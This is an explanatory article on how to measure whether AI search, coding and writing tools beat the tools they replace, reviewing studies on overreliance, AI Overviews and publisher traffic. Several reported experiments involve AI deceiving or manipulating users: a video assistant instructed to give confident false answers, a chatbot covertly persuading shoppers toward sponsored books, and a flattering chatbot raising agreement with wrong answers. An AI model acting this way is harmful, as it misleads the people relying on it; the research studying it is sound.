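# Do AI tools improve on the tools they replace? Evidence from search, coding and writing

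## What it takes to show that an AI tool beats the one it replaced

Over the past few years, much everyday computer work has moved to tools built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions that people used to type into a search engine, and search engines now show an AI summary above their links. Coding assistants write and change code, work for which programmers used to rely on autocompletion, documentation and question-and-answer forums. Writing assistants draft emails and reports inside the word processor.

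Organisations that deploy an AI tool tend to describe its success by how many people use it, how satisfied they are, how often its answers are right and how much time users believe it saves. These figures all describe people who have the tool. To show improvement, evaluators have to compare what those people achieve with the tool to what they would have achieved on the same tasks without it, which is called the *counterfactual*. If a student asks a chatbot for the year of a treaty, the counterfactual is the answer the student would have found with a search engine and the minutes the search would have taken. The *baseline* is the older tool or way of working used for comparison. For a coding assistant, it might be the same editor with the assistant switched off. *Uplift* is the improvement in performance that the AI tool causes compared with the baseline, and it can be negative.

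### What adoption figures leave out

An *adoption claim* is a claim of benefit based on usage, satisfaction, output counts or users' own estimates, with no comparison to a group working without the AI.

Usage figures show that people choose a tool, but they may choose it because it works better, because it sits at the top of the screen or because their employer pays for it. A tool that gives muddled answers can also raise its own usage, since people have to ask again. Counting how often people follow the AI's advice is little better as evidence. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right on two thirds of a set of yes-or-no decisions and people who follow it two thirds of the time. At that same rate of reliance, they get every decision right if they overrule the AI only where it is wrong, and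 one third right if they overrule it only where it is right.

Satisfaction ratings can miss errors, because someone who has accepted a wrong answer does not usually know that it was wrong and so rates it like a right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure reliance on AI and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people follow the AI when they should.

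An accuracy rate measures a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't show on its own whether the chatbot beats the search engine it replaced. A chatbot that gets 91% of questions right is an improvement if people got 80% right with the search engine, but not if they got 95%. The rate also doesn't measure how often users end up with the right answer, which is what matters.

To report how much time an AI tool saved, users must estimate how long the task would have taken without it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people also tend to expect a bigger saving than they get, at least on simple tasks, mainly because they underestimate how long the job takes with the AI. Even accurate timing can mislead if it ignores errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes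 by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six, but sends it out with two wrong figures. Lijo proposes timing both workflows in full, up to the point where somebody uses the result, and having an auditor check both for errors without knowing which is which.

### Estimating the counterfactual

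A person can do a task for the first time only once, so every method has to use other people or other tasks to estimate how that person would have done with the other tool. The strongest method is the *randomised trial*, which assigns people or tasks by chance to the AI tool or the baseline. For example, a researcher might toss a coin to decide whether each participant answers a list of factual questions with a chatbot or a search engine. The people or tasks assigned to the baseline form the *control group*. In a trial that randomises programming tasks, the control group is the bug fixes that programmers have to write without AI. According to HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's manual on evaluation, assigning by chance balances the groups on factors nobody has thought of as well as on the known ones. Software suits this method because whoever runs it controls who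 gets access and when. Where everyone already has access, the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising encouragement or training instead.

Without random assignment, a comparison is prone to *selection effects*, which are biases that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those outside it. For example, colleagues who volunteer to test a writing assistant may already be the fastest writers, so comparing them with everyone else would make the assistant look more helpful than it is. Randomising does not remove the problem completely, because people still decide whether to enter the trial. Programmers who gain most from AI may refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without it, and the trial then understates the benefit. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has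 encountered such refusals. Usage logs overstate the benefit, because people use AI for the tasks on which it helps most.

When an organisation has already begun handing out a tool, evaluators can still use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among those who have not yet adopted. Suppose an office with a new writing assistant goes from 20 reports a week to 26, while a similar office still waiting for it goes from 20 to 24. The estimated effect is two reports a week. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given six, and the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* treats such comparisons as weak evidence because many other things could have caused the change. Difference-in-differences assumes that output in the two offices would have changed by the same amount if neither had received the assistant. Nobody can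 observe this directly, though similar trends in earlier months make it easier to believe. The assumption fails if, for example, people tend to take up the tool just as they start a busy new project.

Chance also affects every estimate. A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. If a trial finds that programmers finish 10% faster with AI, but the interval runs from 5% slower to 25% faster, the AI may be slowing them down. Small studies have wide intervals and can miss a real effect, so an interval that includes zero does not prove that a tool makes no difference. HM Treasury warns that small studies can also report effects that do not exist.

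Even in a large, careful trial, programmers normally do each task only once, with AI or without. The trial can therefore establish the average effect but, as Lijo points out, can only put bounds on the share of tasks where the AI helped. An average gain of 20% could come from a small benefit on every task, or from large benefits on some tasks and losses on others.

The other limit is the choice of baseline. People may do better with a chatbot than with no outside help but worse than with a search engine, so the baseline should be whatever they would otherwise have used. The UK government advises evaluators to document this "business as usual" precisely before the AI is introduced, though its guidance uses "baseline" slightly more narrowly, to mean the state of affairs before a roll-out. The baseline can also include AI by accident, because participants assigned to an ordinary search engine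 may read the AI summary at the top of the results.

### Overreliance and the break-even point

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI tool's output when it is wrong and the user could have done better without it. The second condition matters because a user who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by following a wrong answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. A programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole, despite knowing enough to act differently, is overrelying on the tool, whatever they might say about trusting it. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), over-reliance likewise means trusting the AI where its performance is inferior.

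How much of this can a tool carry and still beat the baseline? Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right. Users answer correctly at rate *r* when it is right and at rate *w* when it is wrong. Typically *r* falls a little short of 1, because people misread or reject some good answers, and *w* is above zero because they catch some bad ones. On a share *p* × *r* of all questions the AI is right and so is the user. On a share (1 − *p*) × *w* the AI is wrong and the user gets there regardless. Adding the two:

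accuracy with AI = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w* = *w* + *p* × (*r* − *w*)

Let *b* be the rate at which people answer correctly with the baseline tool. The AI helps when *w* + *p* × (*r* − *w*) is greater than *b*. Subtract *w* from both sides and divide by *r* − *w*, which is positive as long as users do better with right answers in front of them than with wrong ones, and the condition becomes:

*p* > (*b* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

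As an invented example, let *r* be 0.92, *w* be 0.35 and *p* be 0.91. Users with the AI then reach an accuracy of 0.91 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.35, or about 0.87. To beat a baseline of 0.80, the AI needs to be right more than 79% of the time, and at 91% it is well above that. To beat a baseline of 0.90, it needs to be right more than 96% of the time, so the same tool makes the same users less accurate.

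In this formula, even a flawless AI only brings users up to *r*, so if the baseline were 0.93, improving the model alone would not be enough. Users could also beat the 0.90 baseline with *p* still at 0.91 if they recovered from about 70% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 35%.

In the example, the users score 0.87, lower than the 0.91 the AI scores by itself. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI is more accurate than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair also beats the AI alone. Replacing a search engine with a chatbot requires only something like augmentation, in which people are more accurate with the chatbot than with the search engine. So a tool can be a sensible replacement even though its users spoil some of its good answers.

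The single number *b* doesn't show where the losses fall. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people using the older tool correctly answer 82% of the questions the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, which averages to the 0.80 above. With the AI, they score 92% on the first group, a gain of ten points, and 35% on the second, a loss of twenty-five points, which is the overreliance. People still score higher overall with the AI because the first group is about ten times as large. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the wrong answers are about, which can't be determined from an average.

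Raising *p* in the formula may also not be enough to account for a newer model, because *r* and *w* depend on how carefully people check. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker weighs the minutes spent checking against the harm from a missed error. As the AI improves, the worker checks less, so the work gets faster but errors slip through at the same rate, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The result relies on strong assumptions (each draft contains at most one error that matters, and the worker knows the AI's true error rate), and Lijo labels it a prediction, but it is a reason to measure *r* and *w* again for each new tool.

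### Speed gain and value gain

*Speed gain* is how much faster people do given tasks with AI. *Value gain* is how much more useful work they produce with it, allowing for changes in which tasks they choose. METR gives the example of researchers who have an AI build an interactive dashboard for their data. Suppose, using invented figures, that the dashboard would take ten hours by hand and takes two with AI, and that it is worth about as much to the project as three hours of ordinary work. The speed gain is fivefold, and the researchers might report in a survey that they saved eight hours. But they wouldn't have spent ten hours on something worth three, so without AI they would not have built the dashboard. The value gain is one hour, which is the three hours the dashboard is worth minus the two spent on it.

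In a note on how people switch tasks, METR (2026) put bounds on the gain in value from AI. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (packages of code changes for colleagues to review), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between these figures, depending on how useful the extra pull requests are. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the bounds widen to 67% and 200%.

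This ordering of the figures holds if people choose their tasks well and judge correctly how much AI speeds up each one. Under those assumptions, asking someone how long this month's work would have taken without AI gives the largest speedup of the available figures, because it measures the new workload. If people do a task only because AI makes it so quick, METR calls it a "Cadillac Task". METR acknowledges that people act on the gains they perceive, which could reverse the order in practice.

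### Four outcomes to compare

A comparison between an AI tool and its predecessor can report up to four outcomes, including accuracy and speed. Accuracy is the share of final answers, programs or documents that prove correct when someone checks them. Speed is the time people take to produce them, including checking and repairs. When the two conflict, Lijo suggests dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

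Understanding is what users know or can do afterwards without the tool. It needs its own test, because a person can submit a correct answer from a chatbot without being able to explain it.

Overreliance is the hardest of the four to measure, because researchers have to know which of the AI's answers were wrong and how people would have done on those questions without it. A control group shows how people do without the AI on average. Many experiments instead use a method that Raees and Papangelis describe, in which people answer first, then see the AI's advice and can change their answers. Researchers can then see whether each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The method is somewhat unrealistic, since few people write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot.

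## Choosing a product with an AI search tool or a search engine

In spring 2023, as Microsoft was adding a chatbot to its search engine, its researchers compared an AI search tool with an ordinary search engine. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) included one question that the researchers knew the AI tended to get wrong.

Their participants played the owner of a city delivery business who needs a vehicle that holds many packages but is short enough to park. They saw five pairs of SUVs, one pair at a time, and had to pick the one in each pair with more cargo space (rear seats folded down) relative to its length. Each pair had one right answer, which anyone could find by looking up four measurements and doing two divisions.

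The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each a flat $4. They randomly assigned each person to either a search engine built on Bing, with the usual links and snippets, or a tool built on GPT-3.5, then the most advanced model OpenAI offered to outside developers. The AI tool answered in prose, without links, and could not refer back to earlier questions. The researchers left out conversation so that the two groups would differ only in the kind of answer they received.

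The first four pairs came from eight popular vehicle models that GPT-3.5 usually handled well. The fifth pair was the same for everybody and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give that car's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier vehicle look smaller.

| | Search engine | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per pair | 2.5 | 1.9 |
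| Complexity of queries (up to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth pair | 93% | 47% |

Complexity here is the number of vehicles, measurements and calculations in a query. AI users often asked for the whole comparison at once, while search users typed something like a single model's name and often landed on a page that already compared the two cars.

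The three-point lead for AI search on the first four pairs could easily be chance. The gap on the fifth pair is far too large to be chance, even though the confidence intervals are wide (76% to 98% for the search engine, 34% to 61% for the AI).

Of the 51 people using the AI tool, the 27 who received a wrong answer about the fifth pair all chose the wrong vehicle, and the 24 who received a right answer all chose correctly. None of the 27 then rephrased the query or looked up a measurement again. The wording of the query made much of the difference. Among people who sent a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's question, while those who got a right answer tended to use their own words. The AI group rated the reliability of its results as highly as the search group did, so the misled users apparently did not notice the errors.

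These counts can be used in the break-even formula. On the fifth pair, users were always right when the AI was right (*r* = 1) and never right when it was wrong (*w* = 0), so their accuracy equaled the AI's, 24 out of 51. Users' accuracy with the search engine was 0.93, so the AI would have needed to be right 93% of the time on that question to match it. For the first four pairs, Spatharioti and colleagues do not report how often the AI erred, so *r* and *w* cannot be separated.

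Across all five pairs, the AI group got about 86% right and the search group about 92%. The AI group made roughly seven more errors per hundred choices but saved 1.8 minutes on each choice. By Lijo's ratio of minutes saved to extra errors, the AI is better only if a wrong choice is less harmful than losing about 26 minutes, and buying the wrong van is a good deal worse than that. But this result depends heavily on one pair in five being a trap, a proportion the researchers chose.

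### Colour-coding the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make the errors easier to spot. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and assigns each one a probability. If the model gave a measurement a probability of 50% or less, the tool highlighted it in red. Another version also highlighted the more probable measurements in green. OpenAI did not supply these probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used the older GPT-3 instead. This time, all 120 participants used AI search. They compared three pairs of vehicles, and the third pair was the trap.

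On the third pair of vehicles, 26% of participants chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% with red and green. The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who began by asking for a full comparison of the two vehicles, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text. The extra queries took some time on the third pair, and ratings of the tool did not change significantly.

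The experiment's design favored the remedy, though. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third pair, so a second query usually corrected the error. The red marks also appeared where the errors were. Outside the laboratory, a model can be confident in a wrong answer and leave it unmarked, and Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities don't necessarily track correctness. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a warning that is accurate and easy to act on, and even then more than four in ten chose wrongly.

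### Newer chatbots with web search to hand

GPT-3.5, now several generations old, answered from memory, whereas current chatbots can search the web and link to their sources. Users can also check an answer in another tab. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people still over-rely on a chatbot when checking is that easy. The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4.1, which had searched the web and cited links. For each person, three of the six answers were wrong. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search, participants could use any other source they liked, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

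Some people habitually checked the chatbot's answers and others did not. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI page on every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. People were not detectably more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot's answer was wrong. The strongest predictor of checking was general trust in chatbots. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about one-fifteenth the odds of opening a non-AI page. People were also somewhat more likely to open one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

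Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who checked every answer and found half of them wrong might well report less trust as a result, so part of the link between checking and trust may come from checking affecting trust.

Visits to other AI tools predicted better answers, but visits to ordinary websites did not, so the researchers suggest using a second AI to verify the first. However, the difference was between people who generally consulted other AI tools and those who didn't. A given person did no better on the questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. This looks like a selection effect, with more capable users happening to use more AI.

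Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. This version roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. Warmth had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong.

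The experiment showed that many users don't check even when they can. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done better with Google alone.

One way round this is to show everybody the evidence. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people answers to general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Some answers were accurate, some contained a small invented detail and some were plainly absurd. One group saw only the answers, another saw them beside the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search for each question. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

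Ratings of answers with a small falsehood fell from 3.66 with no search results to 3.37 with fixed results and 3.42 with people's own searches. Ratings of absurd answers fell from 3.01 to about 2.64 with either kind of search results. People who searched for themselves also rated accurate answers slightly higher. These shifts are real but modest, since the subtly false answers still scored above the midpoint of the scale even though about nine in ten sets of results contained the correct answer. The developer also has a reason not to show the results, because people who saw them rated the AI itself lower, at about 3.3 against 3.55.

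### Finding facts in videos

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) included the control group that Yazan and colleagues lacked and used a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They asked 917 people to answer nine questions, in three rounds, about a Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. Every answer was in a set of short YouTube videos. The control group had only the videos, and a second group also had an AI assistant that had processed them. A third group had the same assistant, but in the last round the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible, confident and false answers.

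The researchers report results separately for people who did and didn't watch the part of the video containing the answer. Participants chose whether to watch it, so the separate results need careful interpretation. Averaging the two groups' results, weighted by group size, restores the randomised comparison. For the longer videos (one to five minutes), accuracy was then roughly 76% with videos alone, 88% with the helpful assistant and 40% with the deceiving one.

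The formula can be applied again to those three figures. The helpful assistant was right about 90% of the time on the longer videos, and the deceiving one about 10%. If users treated the planted errors as they would treat natural ones, they were right about 94% of the time when the AI was right (*r*) and 34% of the time when it was wrong (*w*). On that assumption, users do better with the AI than with the videos alone whenever the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, and Gemini was well above that.

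AI helped more with the videos than with the SUVs mostly because people did worse on the video task without it. With a search engine, people chose the right vehicle 93% of the time on the hard pair, so an AI tool could improve the result only slightly but could make it much worse. Searching through several minutes of video is slow and error-prone, so an assistant that makes a fair number of mistakes is still an improvement. Using the assistant was also faster, by about 25% on long videos and 10% on short ones.

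Most users again failed to notice when things went wrong, and average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups. In the last round, people given long videos and the deceiving assistant asked the AI without watching the relevant part for 51% of their answers. A minority did become suspicious. With short videos, people using the deceiving assistant asked the AI and then checked the video for 16% of their answers, compared with 8% for people using the helpful assistant.

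### Choosing by taste

Unlike most shopping, the SUV task had a right answer. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to find a live event they would like to attend from a catalogue of about 4,000. Some could win tickets to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose well. One group used drop-down filters and a keyword box, one used a chatbot that could recommend only events in the catalogue, and one had both.

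People using only the chatbot took 3.57 minutes on average to pick an event, compared with 2.75 minutes for people using filters, and were less satisfied with their choice (5.32 against 5.88 out of 7). The group with both tools did about as well as the group with filters. Chat alone was worse only for people who were browsing, while those who already had a particular artist or team in mind did just as well with it. Without a menu, people guessed what was in the catalogue, often asked for something too specific, and then tended to take one of the first suggestions.

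Spatharioti and colleagues had expected AI search to offer even larger advantages in open-ended searches, but this result is evidence against that. It may not apply to the open web, where users have no neat filters to fall back on. Newer models made no difference either, but Allu and Kagan changed only the model that worded the replies. The same system picked the events throughout.

A chatbot can also steer shoppers towards sponsored products without saying anything false. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an eBook from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people picked one, close to what chance would produce. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not raise the share significantly. When the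 researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%, and results were similar across five recent models.

A warning had much less effect here than the red highlighting did. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books "Sponsored", reduced the share who chose one to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. One plausible reason is that users can look up a number highlighted in red, while a sponsored label gives them nothing to check. A sponsored book may also be a good choice. People who had faced a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so these choices don't count as overreliance in the strict sense.

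### How often users would meet an error

Most of these findings about overreliance come from errors that researchers selected or planted. About half the AI group saw a wrong answer on the fifth SUV pair, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, and about nine in ten were wrong in the last round with the deceiving video assistant. This is a reasonable way to study how users respond to errors, but it doesn't show how often they would meet them. The selection was also one-sided, since Spatharioti and colleagues looked for a vehicle that the AI would get wrong, but not for one that the AI would get right and web pages would mislead people about.

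There is some evidence that such errors have become harder to find. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions from a public collection in which users had marked two AI systems' answers as bad. By the time they ran the study, current models answered most of those questions correctly, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves, about details on which sources disagree. The helpful video assistant, which had no planted errors, was right 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the round and the length of the video, and people who had it did better than the control group.

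In the formula, *r* and *w* can be estimated from experiments with planted errors, while *p* has to come from the questions people really ask. This justifies planting errors if *w* stays the same when *p* changes, but it probably doesn't. Over three rounds with the helpful assistant and long videos, the share of answers that came from the AI alone rose from 37% to 59%. People who rarely catch a tool's errors check it less, as Lijo's model predicts, so a rate of catching errors measured when errors are common may be too high for a tool that seldom makes them. But someone spending their own money on a car has more reason to check than someone earning $4.

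The SUV experiment allows a rough estimate of how rare the traps would have to be. Suppose a share *h* of a person's questions resemble the fifth pair and the rest resemble the first four. AI search is then more accurate if

0.953 × (1 − *h*) + 0.47 × *h* > 0.923 × (1 − *h*) + 0.93 × *h*

which holds when *h* is below about 0.06, or one question in sixteen. Even that allowance rests on the three-point lead on ordinary questions, which may be chance. If the lead is really zero, any traps at all leave the AI users less accurate, though still about twice as fast. None of these experiments measured *h* for a current search tool on the questions its users type in.

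## Google Search with and without AI Overviews

The people who compared SUVs or searched videos used an AI tool because researchers had given them one. Google similarly gives its users AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear by default above the links on many results pages, whereas people choose to open a chatbot. Google's Gemini model writes each summary from web pages that the search engine retrieves, and the summary links to those pages.

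Google added Overviews to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). In July 2025 Google said they had more than 2 billion users.

How often an Overview appears depends on the search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Overviews appeared for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries entered into Google in March and April 2026. Half of these queries were about sports, and many were only a word or two long. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions. In ordinary browsing on American desktop computers in January 2026, about 41% of searches triggered one.

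### Google's evidence

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in an August 2025 blog post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, that people were "happier with the experience" and searching more than ever (Reid, 2025). She also wrote that total clicks from Google to other websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that their average quality had risen.

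The claims that users are happier and that they search more are both about adoption. The first has no figures or comparison group. The second compares the present with the past, and people may search more for many reasons.

The claim about clicks uses the year before as its baseline, but Google had switched on Overviews for American users in May 2024, so most or all of that period already included them. Overviews could also reduce clicks without the total falling. In a hypothetical example, if searches grew by 10% in a year while Overviews cut clicks per search by 9%, total clicks would stay about the same, but websites would have received 10% more without Overviews.

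Reid defines a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly click back to the results. In a 2026 interview, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she added that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves. If she is right, removing the Overviews should bring back mainly short, shallow visits.

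### Hiding the Overviews

Google could test the effect of AI Overviews by switching them off for a random sample of users, and may well have done so privately. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this from outside the company, using a browser extension that changes the results page before the user sees it.

The researchers recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and the extension checked their recent browsing history to exclude people who were rarely online. According to the trade news site PPC Land, 3,710 people began the screening and 1,065 entered the experiment. The people removed included 19 who rated search results for Google as a job.

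The extension then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google looked the same as usual. For 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search. The researchers tracked searches and clicks for two weeks.

In the second arm, the extension still recorded when Google had supplied an Overview, even though the user never saw it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without a visible Overview. They could also use searches where Google supplied no Overview as a placebo test. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so any difference between the two groups there would mean that they differed in some other way.

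The table gives figures from the paper's June 2026 revision for searches with an Overview, and from the April draft for the rest.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an Overview: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches that trigger an Overview: share with no such click | 73% | 54% |
| Other searches: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
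| Other searches: share with no such click | 50% | 47% |
| Satisfaction with Google Search (out of 5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Quality of information (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ease of finding information (out of 5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its abstract that when an Overview appears, it reduces organic clicks, which exclude clicks on advertisements, by 39.8% and makes a search with no click 34.5% more likely. The April draft had a similar 38% fall in organic clicks, from 0.61 per search without Overviews to 0.38 with them. The small differences in the placebo searches could be chance, and clicks on advertisements did not change detectably.

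More than 87% of Overviews appeared at the very top of the page, and nearly all of the effect came from those searches. Hiding an Overview that appeared lower down made no difference. This doesn't prove that position is the cause, because Google chooses where each Overview goes and may place it lower for searches where people want to click anyway.

Two other findings support the main result. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so it is very unlikely that they clicked more to please the researchers. After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups, hiding Overviews from people who had seen them and restoring them to people who had not. Sen said in a podcast interview, Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the results were consistent.

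The April draft also has data on Google's claim that people search more with Overviews. People who saw them made about 98 searches in two weeks, compared with about 93 for people who didn't. The difference could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from about 12 fewer searches with Overviews to about 22 more, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate increase. People with Overviews still made roughly 15% fewer clicks to outside sites in total, about 51 compared with about 60.

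### Search quality and click quality

When people clicked through to a website, the researchers measured how long they stayed, how often they used the back button, and how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything. None of these differed between the two groups. This is evidence against Reid's account, because if Overviews mainly removed shallow visits, the remaining visits would have looked better on average than those in the group without Overviews.

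This evidence is not conclusive. Sen noted in the interview that the study had no data on purchases and that Google may be measuring something else. Clicks on the links inside Overviews might be the unusually good ones, but they made up only about 8% of the total, too few to analyse separately.

In the survey at the end, people were equally satisfied with Google whether or not they had seen Overviews, and they rated the quality of the information and the ease of finding it the same. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience.

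That conclusion depends on a survey in which people gave their ratings from memory after two weeks, and Agarwal conceded that this could miss small gains in convenience. Saving ten seconds on each of forty searches is a real benefit, but few people would remember it as a reason to raise their rating from 4 to 5. People sent to AI Mode did give much lower ratings, but that only shows that the survey could detect a large effect.

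A small experiment on a different search engine gives weak evidence of minor benefits. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, had 30 people use a search engine for social science research with and without an AI summary of the top five results. Workload, satisfaction and confidence were all better with the summaries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. These users were also looking for documents to read, while many people on Google just want an answer.

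More importantly, Agarwal and Sen tested neither accuracy nor time saved. Their participants searched for whatever they liked, so there was no right answer to check against. A user who didn't click might have found a correct answer in five seconds or believed a wrong one. Satisfaction is not a reliable guide to which happened, as the SUV experiment showed. When they registered the trial, the researchers listed time spent on the results page as an outcome, but that would not measure how long people took to find a correct answer, because those who click do much of their reading on other sites.

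The results for AI Mode are weaker still. People in that group averaged 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 for the group with ordinary Google, and rated their satisfaction at 2.9 out of 5. But many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, some by installing a second extension that forces Google to show plain links. Those who stayed were probably the ones who minded AI Mode least, so the full group might have rated it lower. The dropouts' effect on the click figures is harder to guess. The study also sent every search through a chatbot, which is a harsher test than letting people choose it when it suits them.

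### Wikipedia and other publishers

Before this experiment, most evidence about traffic came from comparing searches that had an Overview with searches that didn't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

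Such a comparison is open to selection effects, because Overviews tend to appear on longer queries and on questions, where people might click less anyway. In the experiment, when Overviews were hidden, people clicked 0.61 times per search where Google had supplied one and 0.66 times where it hadn't, according to the April draft. These rates are almost the same, so most of the gap in ordinary browsing is probably due to the Overviews themselves.

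Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of AI Overviews on Wikipedia. English Wikipedia gets about 40% of its traffic from the United States, where Google introduced Overviews in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions live in countries where Google did not introduce Overviews by default until 2025 or later. They matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French ones, and counted visits from search engines from December 2023 to December 2024.

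The reported averages are enough to reproduce the estimate. Average monthly search visits to an English article fell from 4,222 before May 2024 to 3,559 afterwards, a drop of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions, which had no Overviews, fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. If the English articles had fallen by the same percentage, they would have had 3,764 visits, and the actual figure is 5.45% below that. Comparison with the French versions gives 4.82%. Comparing the English articles only with their own earlier traffic would have made the effect look about three times as large.

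The researchers estimate that this is roughly 100 million visits a month. These figures come from an October 2026 revision and replace an earlier estimate of about 15%, which Xu and colleagues still quote.

The estimate assumes that English and German readership would have kept moving together without Overviews. They had done so closely in the five months before, but that is a short record. Agarwal and Sen point out that other events in the same months could have affected English readers differently. If Americans were taking up ChatGPT faster than Germans, for example, the estimate would wrongly attribute some of the readership lost to ChatGPT to Overviews.

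On the other hand, the 5% drop understates the effect on searches that showed an Overview, because most readers of English Wikipedia weren't in the United States and many American searches didn't trigger one. If the whole drop came from American readers, their visits from search fell by roughly 12% to 14%. That is close to the 15% loss of total clicks in the browser experiment, although Overviews may have been more common by then.

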